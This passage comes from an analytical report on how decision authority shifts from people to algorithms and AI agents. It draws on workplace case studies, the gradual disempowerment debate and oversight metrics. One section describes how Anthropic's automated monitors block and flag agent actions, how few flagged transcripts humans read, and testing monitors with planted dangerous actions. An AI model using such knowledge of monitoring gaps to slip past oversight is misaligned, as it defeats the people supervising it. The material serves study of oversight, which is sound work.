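Agents also initiate much of their contact with users. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* highlights a finding that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it. This tendency could help the ticket company, whose product manager could have settled the booking fee in a few seconds if the agent had asked. But people's say over a detail often depends on whether the agent asks about it, and the vendor's training strongly influences that.

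### Agents that check other agents

Because there is so much code to read, companies now use AI to check it as well. Osmani describes Auto-review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which passes some of the final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. Before this, he says, people squinted at the changes, followed rules of thumb, asked a colleague or just let the agent be responsible. A second agent is an improvement on the last of these.

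According to Tokenfeed's account of Anthropic's June report, an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the issues that human reviewers missed. That is a good argument for using both, but it doesn't support dropping the human reviewers, because the comparison leaves out the issues they caught. A reviewer from the same model family as the model that wrote the code may also share its assumptions, in which case it would not flag a $50 refund.

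Dividing work among agents could also lead to diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem to the others, as people in groups tend to do. At the ticket company, a planning agent might leave the fee for a reviewing agent to catch, while the reviewing agent checks only whether the code matches the plan. The company could try to prevent this by making one agent responsible for raising such problems, or by giving every agent a written list of problems to look for.

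Either arrangement would give a good deal of influence to whoever sets up the team. A line on the list such as "stop and ask a person before changing what customers pay" would have sent the decision about the booking fee back to the product manager, but someone has to think of writing that line.

At the company level, Anthropic monitors its agents largely with automated systems. One system checks actions before agents take them. IT之家 reports that this system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026, or roughly 21,000. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to people.

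People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time, so some filter is unavoidable. But the filter determines which problems people judge, as the central scoring did in the student housing department. A low rate of blocked actions is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognized the dangerous ones. Planting dangerous actions and counting how many the monitor catches would test this.

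### Language models in other professions

People also delegate important work to AI outside software. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes research by three external groups, including labs at Stanford and Oxford, on roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and Claude Code. In more than half, people delegated a consequential task. However, the conversations don't show what people did with the output. A lawyer who asks for a contract clause may paste it in unread or spend an hour rewriting it.

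*Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) followed eight master's students at Sciences Po in Paris for seven months from September 2024. The students worked in jobs such as legal intern and research assistant, and used chat models, not the agents of late 2026. They donated more than 600 conversations, wrote 400 pages of notes, and met regularly to go over what they had done.

Alcaras and Ricci found that the models changed how the students worked, rather than cleanly taking over tasks or simply helping with them. The students had to break their work into pieces that a model could process. Prompting and correcting cluttered their routines, and they gradually adjusted their expectations to what the model could do. As the model took on repetitive tasks, the students spent more time moving outputs around and felt less accomplishment in their work. A junior employee was therefore redesigning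 part of a professional routine alone, probably without a manager's knowledge, although no formal right to decide had shifted.

Many people hide or play down their use of language models because colleagues might consider it lazy or incompetent, so the researchers held their meetings away from the workplace. TelCo's account managers, by contrast, had exaggerated their use of an algorithm. A manager who relies on what staff report can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much they use AI.

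*From Tool to Agent* uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations where workers remain answerable for outcomes that a system now largely decides, such as when bankers have to explain a loan refusal. The paper's interviews mostly covered systems for diagnosis, lending and scheduling, but the term would also fit an engineer who is responsible for approving 9,000 lines of code after having an hour to read them.

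Alcaras and Ricci call qualitative research on language models thin, and hardly any fieldwork on agents is comparable to Barley's months in radiology or Waardenburg's 31 months with the police. Most of the numbers on agents come from usage records held by the companies that sell them. These records can show that an engineer approved a plan after four seconds, but an observer sitting next to her might know whether she had argued about it with a colleague all morning or approves every plan that quickly.

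### What people still decide

At Anthropic, people still hold the most important formal rights. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), after the listing an independent trust will generally be able to elect and remove a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders. These rights don't depend on how much of the code Claude writes.

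Further down, people set goals and budgets, decide what to release and can switch an agent off. In a passage from the June report, quoted by the link blog skybrian-links, Anthropic imagines people spending most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that consists of setting direction, while Claude does the rest. They could still hold real authority, like the product manager who decided that customers could cancel, but only if they learn enough from the work Claude does to choose a direction well. Engineers who no longer write code may find that harder over time, for the same reasons doctors worry about losing practice.

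The power to stop is also less useful if stopping would be too big a setback. Stopping one change sets a team back an afternoon. If the 45-fold figure is even roughly right, engineers who stopped using AI and went back to their 2024 pace would produce about 2% as much code. Anthropic expects its automation figures to shift if AI companies agree to slow down together, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. A company that slowed down alone would keep the formal right to restart at any time, but its competitors would have kept going in the meantime.

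## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the cases by who nominally decided, who actually decided after the change, and whether anyone got their authority back. It leaves out the colonoscopy clinics and surgical trainees because those studies measured skill and practice, not who made the decisions.

| Case | Nominal decision-maker | Who settled matters afterwards | How authority moved | Who could see it | Reversed? |
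|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student housing department (published 2000) | Building directors | Central scorers, then directors | New hiring routine | Everyone saw the routine; directors noticed its effect later | Some directors went around it |
| Beta Corporation, late 1980s | Consultants | Technical staff and senior managers | Layout rules built into a tool | Staff, but not clients | No |
| Suburban hospital, 1980s | Radiologists | Technologists, for scanning | Radiologists stayed away | Both groups | Not within nine months |
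| Urban hospital, 1980s | Radiologists | Radiologists, later with technologists | Change of staff | Both groups | Not within nine months |
| Dutch police station, 2016–2019 | Police managers | Intelligence officers | They replaced predictions with their own judgment | Intelligence officers, but not managers | Police dropped the system from December 2025 |
| TelCo, by 2016 | Account managers | Data scientists and managers | False reports of success | Account managers and data scientists | No; account managers lost their jobs |
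| German bank, 2017–2025 | Loan consultants, in customers' eyes | The vendor and its system | Management ended consultants' right to decide | Staff, but few customers | Not by 2025 |
| Seed company, 2017–2023 | Seed sorters | Sorting machines | The board bought the machines | Staff | No, but sorters gained a say over where seed went |
| Consumer goods firm, 2018–2022 | Senior managers | Recruiters and the score, for who got an interview | Score used as a filter | Managers saw the filter, but not the recruiters' choices behind it | No |
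| Urbanside hospital, 2019 | Radiologists | Radiologists | It stayed put | – | – |
| Polish job centers, 2014–2019 | Clerks | Ministry officials, or clerks who picked the answers | Secret formula, short interviews, duty to justify changes | Clerks and the ministry | Poland abolished profiling in 2019 |
| NaviHealth, 2022–2023 | Company doctors | Disputed | Targets tied to predicted stays, according to staff | Staff, but few patients | Lawsuit pending |
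| Cigna, 2022 | Company doctors | Largely whoever wrote the list | Rejections in batches | Cigna, but few patients | Lawsuit pending |
| Software teams, 2026 | Engineers who approve changes | For unspecified details, often the agent | More code to review, fewer approvals | Anyone with the usage records | Possible, at a growing cost |

### Conditions that recur

In several cases, only some people could interpret the output. This gave influence to Suburban's technologists, the Dutch intelligence officers and eventually the seed sorters. But anyone at Cigna could have checked whether a billing code was on a list, and the list still settled most claims.

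Disagreeing was often harder than agreeing. Polish clerks had to type a justification, NaviHealth's case managers had a target to meet, and Beta's consultants risked a reprimand. The Dutch police managers faced no such pressure but usually followed the advice.

Superiors withdrew at Suburban and in the Dutch police, and software engineers do something similar when they stop approving each step. At NaviHealth, by contrast, former employees said managers constantly pressed them about discharge dates.

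In some cases, skills declined or never developed. Suburban's radiologists stopped learning to read CT images, and surgical trainees got too little practice with the robot. But TelCo's account managers apparently knew their customers as well as ever when they lost their jobs, and the seed sorters and intelligence officers learned new things.

Reports misstated how people used the system at TelCo, in the Dutch police and in Polish job centers. In the housing department, the directors lost much of their say, and this did not require anyone to misreport anything.

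None of these conditions is present in every case, and none guarantees a shift in authority. Urbanside's breast radiologists had less than three minutes per patient and a tool that gave no reasons, yet they kept making their own decisions. Urban's doctors withdrew from the scanning area for a while without losing authority.

Aghion and Tirole's formula, (1 − E)e, helps explain why authority shifts most when E falls and e rises together. Withdrawal and lost skill lower E, while an ability to interpret the output raises e. The formula doesn't cover penalties for disagreeing, which can stop even a well-informed person from acting on what they know. False reports can conceal a shift in authority that has already happened, as in the Dutch police, or help cause one, as at TelCo.

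### Open delegation and quiet shifts

An organization delegates openly when someone with the right to give a decision away does so knowingly. Management did this at Beta, the German bank, the seed company and the consumer goods firm. Suburban's first radiologist also openly delegated decisions to the technologists.

Authority shifted quietly in the Dutch police, and at Suburban once the inexperienced radiologists began to stay away. It also shifts quietly in a software team whose members switch off approvals one by one. The shift was quiet in Polish profiling too, because parliament approved a program that let clerks change the result, and working conditions then made changes rare.

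At Cigna, and at NaviHealth if the allegations are true, the people who didn't know were instead the patients, who had reason to think that a doctor was considering their case. Managers presumably understood the procedures they had set up. At the German bank, management delegated openly, but consultants then hid the change from customers.

Two cases are mixed. The housing department's administrator redesigned the routine openly, but the directors didn't foresee how much say they would lose. TelCo's management chose to rely on the model but had been misled about how much account managers were using it. Someone can therefore approve a change without knowing what they are giving up.

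### Whether managers and owners gain instead

A competing interpretation is that technology mostly gives managers and owners more power over workers. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin's *Algorithms at Work* (2020) reviews research from several disciplines and describes the workplace as "contested terrain", where employers seek control and workers defend their autonomy. Employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting their options and recommending actions, to evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and to discipline them by replacing or rewarding them.

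Uber didn't show drivers a passenger's destination before they accepted a ride, so they couldn't easily judge whether the ride would pay. They could still refuse, but Uber controlled what they knew when they decided. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Uber lowered E, the probability that the drivers were informed, without changing their formal right to decide.

Kellogg and colleagues also discuss the telecom salespeople, using an early account of the fieldwork. In their version, the salespeople complied only symbolically with recommendations that contradicted their own judgment, and the resulting conflict led the employer to fire many of them. Pachidi and her co-authors, in their later study, put more weight on how this pretence of compliance convinced management that the model worked. In both versions, the employer had the power to end the dispute.

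In *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, Karunakaran, Lebovitz and colleagues (2025) describe "inequality cascades", in which inequality builds up as an organization develops, introduces and uses an AI system. *Algorithmic Management* cites Wood's scale, which runs from systems that call on a human manager when needed to systems in which managers can't intervene. The German bank's loan system is close to the latter.

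The rival reading explains Beta, the bank's consultants and NaviHealth's targets well. It fits the Dutch police less well, because managers there unknowingly lost influence to low-status staff. It doesn't fully fit the German bank either, where control over individual loans went to the vendor, not management.

The two readings partly concern different decisions. Managers and owners usually kept the power to buy a system, reorganize a department or end someone's job. For example, TelCo removed its account managers, Urban moved out four technologists, and the Dutch police scrapped their prediction system. Authority shifted in decisions about individual cases, such as where to send a patrol or whether to grant a loan. A company can therefore tighten its control over staff while its managers understand less about how it makes decisions.

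### Staff who ignored the algorithm

In many workplaces, staff worked mostly as before after an algorithm was introduced. The communication scholar Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 gathered information on four criminal courts in the United States and France. According to Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), editorial managers encouraged writers to track the traffic on their articles, but some writers avoided the figures on principle. Many judges and prosecutors likewise didn't use software that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. The employer's attitude also mattered. Petre's ethnography for the Tow Center found that Gawker Media focused intently on audience figures, while they were more peripheral at The New York Times.

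*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) compares a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. Staff in both feared deskilling and closer surveillance by managers, and they resisted by dragging their feet and obscuring the data the systems relied on. Police officers were under more direct pressure to use the software, whereas legal professionals could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin conclude that discretion still moved to less visible and less accountable parts of the organization. The Polish clerks who chose answers to get the profile they wanted are a similar example.

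Sometimes a tool offers too little to be worth following. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 Pennsylvania judges about a tool that estimated the risk of reoffending and was meant to help them find candidates for alternative sentences. After years of criticism, the state's sentencing commission removed the tool's most controversial parts before judges received it in July 2020. It showed them only either "Additional Information", which suggested ordering a background report, or "NA". Judges called it "useless" and "a non-thing", and the commission's own early analysis found no effect on sentencing. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticized this tool, so the judges weren't simply defending their authority against algorithms.

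Other judges use risk scores, but not necessarily to reach their decisions. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts in 2022 and 2023 about pretrial release decisions. The judges cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions. Hearing transcripts would therefore exaggerate the scores' influence, because a judge who mentions a score may have reached the same decision without it.

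The same problem affects surveys. Esthappan cites a national survey from 2019 in which 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said they always or often decided in line with the recommendations. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% always or often decided as recommended without often agreeing with the scores. Those judges may have been deferring, or they may have reached the same decisions for other reasons.

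Resisting a tool's recommendations does not always protect the people affected, either. Pruss describes research from Kentucky, where judges ignored a tool's recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool was supposed to reform bail, but racial disparities in release grew.

Public opposition can also end a system's use. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that in spring 2020, after local resistance and national criticism, the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a program they had used for a decade to forecast crime. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June.

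Companies may also find little benefit in replacing their managers' judgment. Ahola and Luoma (2026), in *On the difficulty of using algorithms to replace managers in decision making*, compared managers with algorithms at choosing which customers a large industrial company should prioritize. The algorithms worked well technically but didn't clearly beat the managers, who were already good at the task. The benefit also depended on what the company could do for the customers it prioritized. If a company can offer only slightly faster delivery, for example, even a perfect ranking won't help much.

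Some companies may nonetheless want authority to move, so that the improvements they get from algorithms last. *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work* (Amaya and Holweg, 2024) studied four business areas of a multinational energy firm and found that improvements lasted only if the firm also adjusted the practices and structures that determine what counts as valid knowledge. A company that leaves these unchanged may preserve its experts' authority but lose the improvements.

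### Developers who needed the experts

The people who build a system can also depend on those whose work it might take over. Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran's *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* covers AI developers at a large fashion company, called Weave in the paper, from October 2019 to December 2023. The developers reported directly to the chief operating officer and had an ambitious budget, but they couldn't order other departments to explain their work.

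One project was to build a tool for the ten allocators who decided how to distribute about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. The head of the allocators told them to meet the developers, and they were happy to help because the tool would affect the core of their job. They often overrode the existing sales forecasts, which they considered poor. So the developers built a better forecasting tool, and the allocators quickly adopted it.

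By asking for the new forecasts, the allocators may have helped give away some of their authority. One had said, "If you had perfect [sales forecasts], you wouldn't need us anymore." If the new forecasts are good enough that allocators stop overriding them, the forecasts will determine where the stock goes.

The other project was supposed to improve staffing in the stores. No single manager could introduce the developers to all 180 store managers, so the developers picked nine and reached five of them. Scheduling was a minor part of the store managers' work, and they had little time to discuss it. They also disagreed with other departments about what a good schedule was. The finance team wanted lower payroll costs relative to sales, district managers wanted staffing to match customer traffic, and store managers wanted to give their most experienced workers full hours.

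The store managers already had a staffing model that the finance team had commissioned, and they had learned to get around it. One week the model's limit was 1,814 hours, but a manager scheduled 2,116, about 17% more. Another manager admitted to entering a random number and adjusting it until the payroll figure came out right.

The developers eventually adopted the finance team's goal, mainly because that team was the most involved. If store managers had followed the resulting tool, finance would have gained influence over every schedule. But formal backing from executives was not enough to change decisions that 180 people made in different ways. The tool had no discernible effect on the managers' performance, and executives stopped the project and decided to buy a system from another company.

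### How much the cases can establish

These cases show that authority can shift without a change in the organization chart, but not how often it does. Waardenburg observed one police station, and Barley observed two hospitals. Pruss approached 86 judges and got 15 interviews, and says that those who agreed probably knew more about such tools than most.

Researchers and journals also have reason to favor striking cases. Suppose 1,000 workplaces introduce a system and authority shifts in 50 of them. If researchers publish half of the cases with a shift but only 2% of the uneventful ones, readers will see 25 shifts and 19 uneventful cases, so more than half of the published cases will involve something that happens in 5% of workplaces. The studies of resistance help correct this bias, although a tool that everyone ignores can also make a striking case.

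The evidence also differs in quality. The accounts of NaviHealth and Cigna rely on journalism, internal documents, former employees and lawsuits. These sources can reveal things a company would never show a researcher, but former employees and plaintiffs may have grievances, and both companies dispute the accusations. Interviews have a different weakness, because people's view of a system depends on their job. Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta (2024), in *The AI of the Beholder*, found that front-line radiology professionals in England's National Health Service saw AI as encroaching on their work, while others in the same field thought it complemented or enlarged their role. A researcher who interviewed only one group could easily misjudge who was gaining influence.

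Most of the systems were also predictive tools from before 2023. A language model can produce arguments for its recommendation, and an agent can act before anyone approves. This could make it easier for people to lose authority, although being able to question a system could also help them check it. Fieldwork on the older tools can't show which effect is stronger.

What people would have decided without the tools is the hardest thing to establish. Kellogg and colleagues point out that, without comparing decisions made with and without the tools, it isn't clear whether the new processes are better or worse than the old ones. Urbanside comes closest to allowing that comparison, because radiologists formed their own judgments before they saw the tool's, and observers could compare them. Nobody recorded where the Dutch police managers would have sent patrols without a slide.

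## From single workplaces to gradual disempowerment

In most of the workplaces, authority shifted away from the nominal decision-makers, but usually to other people. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people in general could lose influence and be unable to get it back, which is a much stronger claim. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their scenario requires only that companies, governments and individuals keep choosing what works best for them. It doesn't depend on a machine revolt, a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a plan by AI systems to seize power.

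### The argument step by step

1. Institutions such as markets and states serve people partly because they need people's work and judgment.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for that work and judgment in almost every role.
3. Competition rewards organizations that replace people and punishes those that don't.
4. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them do so.
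5. Failures in the economy, culture and the state make each other worse.
6. The loss may become permanent.

People can deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' need for people may matter even more. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive, while one funded by oil revenue can give them less attention. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse an order.

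The fifth step is that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the state taxes AI companies to support everyone. People would still have an income, but they would depend on the state for it, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

Life could stay comfortable for a long time. Suppose people direct 90% of the economy today. If their spending triples while the whole economy grows a hundredfold, they'll be three times as rich but direct only 2.7% of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

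### How far the workplaces support each step

The first step has some support. A Polish clerk could steer a homeless person's profile, and NaviHealth's case managers could take documents to reporters, because both organizations still needed staff to carry out their policies. Software that filled in the forms would probably have done neither. But human discretion doesn't reliably help the people affected. The German bank's consultant, for example, approved a friend for a loan that a stranger might not have got.

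Machines did replace human judgment in sorting seeds and approving loans. Other tools, such as the one Pennsylvania's judges ignored, offered too little to replace anyone. All of these were narrow predictive systems, so AI agents that write most of a company's code are better evidence for the second step. But they are evidence for only one kind of work.

The cases offer less evidence of competitive pressure. It mattered at the German bank, whose online rivals were processing loans in days, but the Dutch police and Poland's labor ministry adopted their systems without having any competitors. None of the studies followed a whole industry to see whether organizations that kept human judgment went out of business.

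The fourth step would require institutions to rely less on people overall, but the cases mostly show them relying on different people. TelCo came to rely on data scientists instead of account managers, and the Dutch police came to rely more on their intelligence officers.

A study of one workplace can't test the fifth step. After some of these cases, courts and legislatures in Poland, the EU and several American states restrained automated decisions. These laws and rulings count against the step, but they don't refute the argument, because those governments still depended on their citizens' work and taxes.

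The cases also do not show a permanent loss of decision authority. Poland abolished profiling, and the Dutch police dropped their crime predictions. Both could do so fairly easily because they had other ways to do the work.

The workplaces are therefore good evidence of how a nominal decision-maker can lose influence, sometimes without noticing, but they don't show that humans as a whole lost any. If a ministry uses a formula to settle 100 cases that clerks used to settle, people still settled all 100, because people chose the formula. The clearest exception is in software teams, where AI agents sometimes settle details that no person has formed a view on.

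### Ten banks that can't go back alone

Extending the argument from one organization to a whole society requires a situation in which everyone is free to take decisions back from AI but would lose too much by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, but their discussion of competition doesn't document an industry where this has happened. An invented example shows how it could happen.

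Ten banks each make 1,000 loans a month and use similar software to approve them. Each bank earns $80 per loan and spends $50,000 a month on its branches. Having staff make the decisions would cost another $50 per loan.

| What the bank does | Loans | Monthly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the software | 1,000 | $30,000 |
| Returns to staff alone and absorbs the cost | 1,000 | −$20,000 |
| Returns to staff alone, charges $50 more and loses 70% of its borrowers | 300 | −$26,000 |
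| Returns to staff together with the other nine, charges $50 more and loses 5% of its borrowers | 950 | $26,000 |

Every bank has the formal right to switch the software off, and all ten could afford to do it together, but a bank that does it alone loses money. An agreement among the banks to raise prices would probably break competition law, so they would need a regulator to require human decisions from all of them. Even that might fail if a foreign online lender kept its software and its lower price.

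The banks might have good reason to want to go back. Suppose staff at each bank wrongly refuse one good applicant in five, but for unrelated reasons. If 1,000 good applicants each try three banks, only about eight will get no loan. Now suppose every bank uses the same software, which wrongly refuses just one in ten but gives each applicant the same answer every time. Then 100 of the 1,000 will get no loan. Each bank makes half as many mistakes, yet more than twelve times as many good applicants get no loan at all. The same could happen in hiring if many employers used one assessment.

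Even here, humans as a whole haven't lost control, because the software's vendor has gained a great deal of it and the government can still step in. But the banks depend on the government to get out of this situation, so it matters whether the government still has reason to listen to refused borrowers. Without the fifth step, the argument describes a problem that ordinary regulation might solve.

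### Whether owners and voters could take control back

People who earn no wages may still own things. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the paper, points out that if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to human owners. If they earn wages, competition among them may push those wages down to their running costs, and governments can tax the rest. Competition also doesn't require AI systems to own property, since an owner can let one run a business unsupervised and still collect the profit.

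The economist Tyler Cowen is also unconvinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. He expects AI to be fairly decentralized, with plenty of human ownership and lasting checks and balances, and sees no reason to think that AI systems around the world would collude against people.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replies in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the argument doesn't depend on collusion. Owners hand over control one at a time, he says, because those who supervise their systems closely lose to competitors who don't. Kulveit, commenting on the essay, adds that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He points out that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has little say over them.

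David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, gave a similar example in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly missed out on the wealth created by the Industrial Revolution. However, Duvenaud conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small income from the machine economy. One reader of the essay also objected that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed.

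Both sides may be right, because an owner can receive a company's profits without making or understanding its decisions, as many shareholders already do. Ownership seems to protect people's income better than their real authority, and it protects only those who own something.

Voters may have less control than they expect. Duvenaud thinks politicians will promise to keep people in charge and then find they can't slow automation without falling behind other countries. He also thinks mass unemployment would give people so much time to protest that governments would restrict their freedom to do so.

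Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks scenarios of gradual disempowerment underestimate how hard people would fight back. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes and political movements. AI often threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers were. In 2023, for example, Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The EU's worker protections might soften the shock of lost jobs, and China's government could control how fast AI spreads.

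This criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions. They argue that these would lose their force once institutions no longer needed the people taking part. Jedlička's example of the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, doesn't settle the matter, because they had little lasting effect. Still, it seems unlikely that a change this large would meet no serious resistance.

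### Whether AI would look after the people it serves

An AI system is aligned with someone if it does what that person wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because human decision-makers are often selfish, close-minded or incompetent. A truthful AI adviser could also warn a president or chief executive that they were about to lose control. In the essay's view, the few people who run the leading countries and AI companies could then agree to prevent this, especially as they would deal with each other repeatedly. A comment on Mowshowitz's article credits Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with the related point that AI systems aligned with a person or organization would eventually start working on the problem themselves.

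In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors replies that good advice may not be enough. Each bank in the example could have a perfectly loyal AI adviser that correctly recommends not going back alone. The author's own example is an arms race in which every state has an AI diplomat. The weaker states might still reject a complicated agreement for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. The author isn't certain, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

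The outcome also depends on whom the AI is aligned with. Kulveit argues that AI aligned with a government as an institution could leave officials merely signing its decisions, while AI aligned with a president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship. The essay asks why officials wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals.

NaviHealth shows why the choice matters even if officials keep control. An AI system that simply followed management's targets wouldn't have asked for more time for patients or talked to a reporter, as some of the case managers did.

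### Whether bad results would correct the mistake

If relying on AI goes badly, people might stop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar argument, that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, which will discourage others from copying them. It adds that a gradual loss gives people time to understand the problem and respond. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what people want. If AI produces most of the culture, it will also influence what people regard as doing well.

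Some mistakes are much easier to correct from results than others. A bank will notice if its software approves loans that borrowers don't repay, but it won't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. Competition doesn't reveal those mistakes either if all ten banks make them, because none looks worse than the rest. Visible results can also mislead. When burglaries fell, Dutch police managers credited an algorithm whose predictions their staff were increasingly discarding.

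Competition may reward people for deferring too much to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams are faster or more capable, they could win even though their work reflects human values less well. For example, a publisher whose editors approve AI-written books without reading them might drive one whose editors choose carefully out of business, as long as the books sell.

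Reliance can also grow when an AI system only gives advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a user's reliance on the advice changes over time. Limiting a system to advice is therefore not automatically safe, because its influence can grow while its formal powers stay the same.

### Whether a few people would end up in control

Critics of the paper often think that power would concentrate in a few people instead of leaving human hands. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that everyone being disempowered even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The leaders of a state that no longer needs its workers still have strong reasons to keep their own power. They wouldn't need to stage a coup, because ordinary market forces could take influence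 away from everyone else.

Kulveit doubts that a few dozen people really control a large state or corporation. He thinks the person nominally in charge is often more a servant of the institution than its master. The managers who nominally directed the Dutch patrols show that someone at the top can lose real authority, but they lost it to their own staff.

The workplace evidence fits a concentration of influence better than a loss of influence by everyone. At TelCo, in Poland's job centers and at the German bank, authority over many decisions moved to a small group of managers, officials or vendor staff. The distinction might matter little to a refused borrower, who has no influence either way. But it affects whether the shift can be reversed, because a small group in control could give influence back, though it might not want to.

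Gradual disempowerment may also make other disasters more likely. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, a personal estimate that can't be checked with workplace studies. But he thinks the most likely course is for people to lose some influence gradually before alignment fails or AI takes over more quickly. In that case, gradual disempowerment would cause harm by leaving people less able to respond.

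### Reduced influence and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions isn't by itself permanent disempowerment. People would first have to hand over important decisions, then lose meaningful influence, and finally lose any realistic way of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. If people can still replace a system and have institutions that can change the arrangement, their influence is reduced but recoverable. The ten banks are in this position as long as a regulator can act for all of them.

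In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes how the last step might happen after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. In this scenario, governments treat human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and gradually remove it. A series of visible crises also uses up money and experts, leaving fewer people to work on slower problems. Once human expertise falls below a certain threshold, rebuilding it costs more than any government will pay.

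In Sahoo's simulation, this takes 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions and reserving some attention for the most important problems extend that to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent the outcome. These figures come from a model, not a real government, so their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

A simpler calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose an office has 100 experienced officials and needs at least 40 of them to train newcomers. If 10% leave each year and nobody replaces them, the office falls below 40 in the ninth year. If only 5% leave each year, it falls below 40 in the eighteenth. But if 10% leave and the office trains five new people a year, the number levels off at 50. Training enough replacements can therefore prevent a shortage that slower departures would only delay.

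Sahoo recommends measures of the second kind, including protected budgets for long-term work and a requirement that people deliberate over certain important decisions themselves. Sahoo accepts that these measures would be slow and wasteful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more any such safeguard burdens an organization, the more the organization gains by getting around it. They also warn that if only some countries adopt safeguards, people may end up with the least influence in the strongest economies.

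## Early warning indicators

It helps to notice a shift in authority early, because an organization can take a decision back most easily while its staff still have the skill and time to make it. The override rate is the easiest figure to check, since a system in which people accept or reject recommendations can also record their choices, but on its own it is very weak evidence of who is deciding.

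### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 recommendations and override 100 of them. An expert later studies those 100 cases and finds that the system was wrong in 60. That may be excellent work or nearly useless, depending on how many errors the system made in total:

| | System made 500 errors | System made 100 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewers caught | 60 (12%) | 60 (60%) |
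| Errors they let through | 440 | 40 |
| Correct recommendations they overrode | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 480 | 80 |

Changes in the override rate over time are just as hard to interpret. If the system's errors rise from 100 to 500 and reviewers still catch 60, the override rate stays at 1% while the share of errors they catch falls from 60% to 12%. If errors fall from 500 to 100 and reviewers keep catching 12%, justified overrides drop from 60 to 12. A manager who watches only the override rate would miss the deterioration and might mistake the improvement for rubber-stamping.

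People also influence decisions without overriding the system. Poland's override rate of 0.58% left out the clerks who picked answers to get the profile they wanted. Asking staff how much they rely on a system can also mislead, since they may pretend to use it, as TelCo's account managers did.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control without the substance. It recommends tracking the quality of overrides, how often staff escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes. These would all help, but judging the quality of overrides covers only the cases where somebody objected, so it would not detect the 440 errors among the 9,900 recommendations that reviewers accepted.

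One way to find missed errors is to have an expert recheck a random sample of accepted recommendations. In a sample of 400, the expert should find about 18 errors if the system made 500 in total, but only one or two if it made 100. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly proposes that AI companies track defects in AI-generated work, including whether a person reviewed the work and whether the defect was found during review, between review and release, or after release. A growing share of defects found late would suggest that review is getting weaker. Neither method counts errors that even an expert can't recognize.

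### Planting errors

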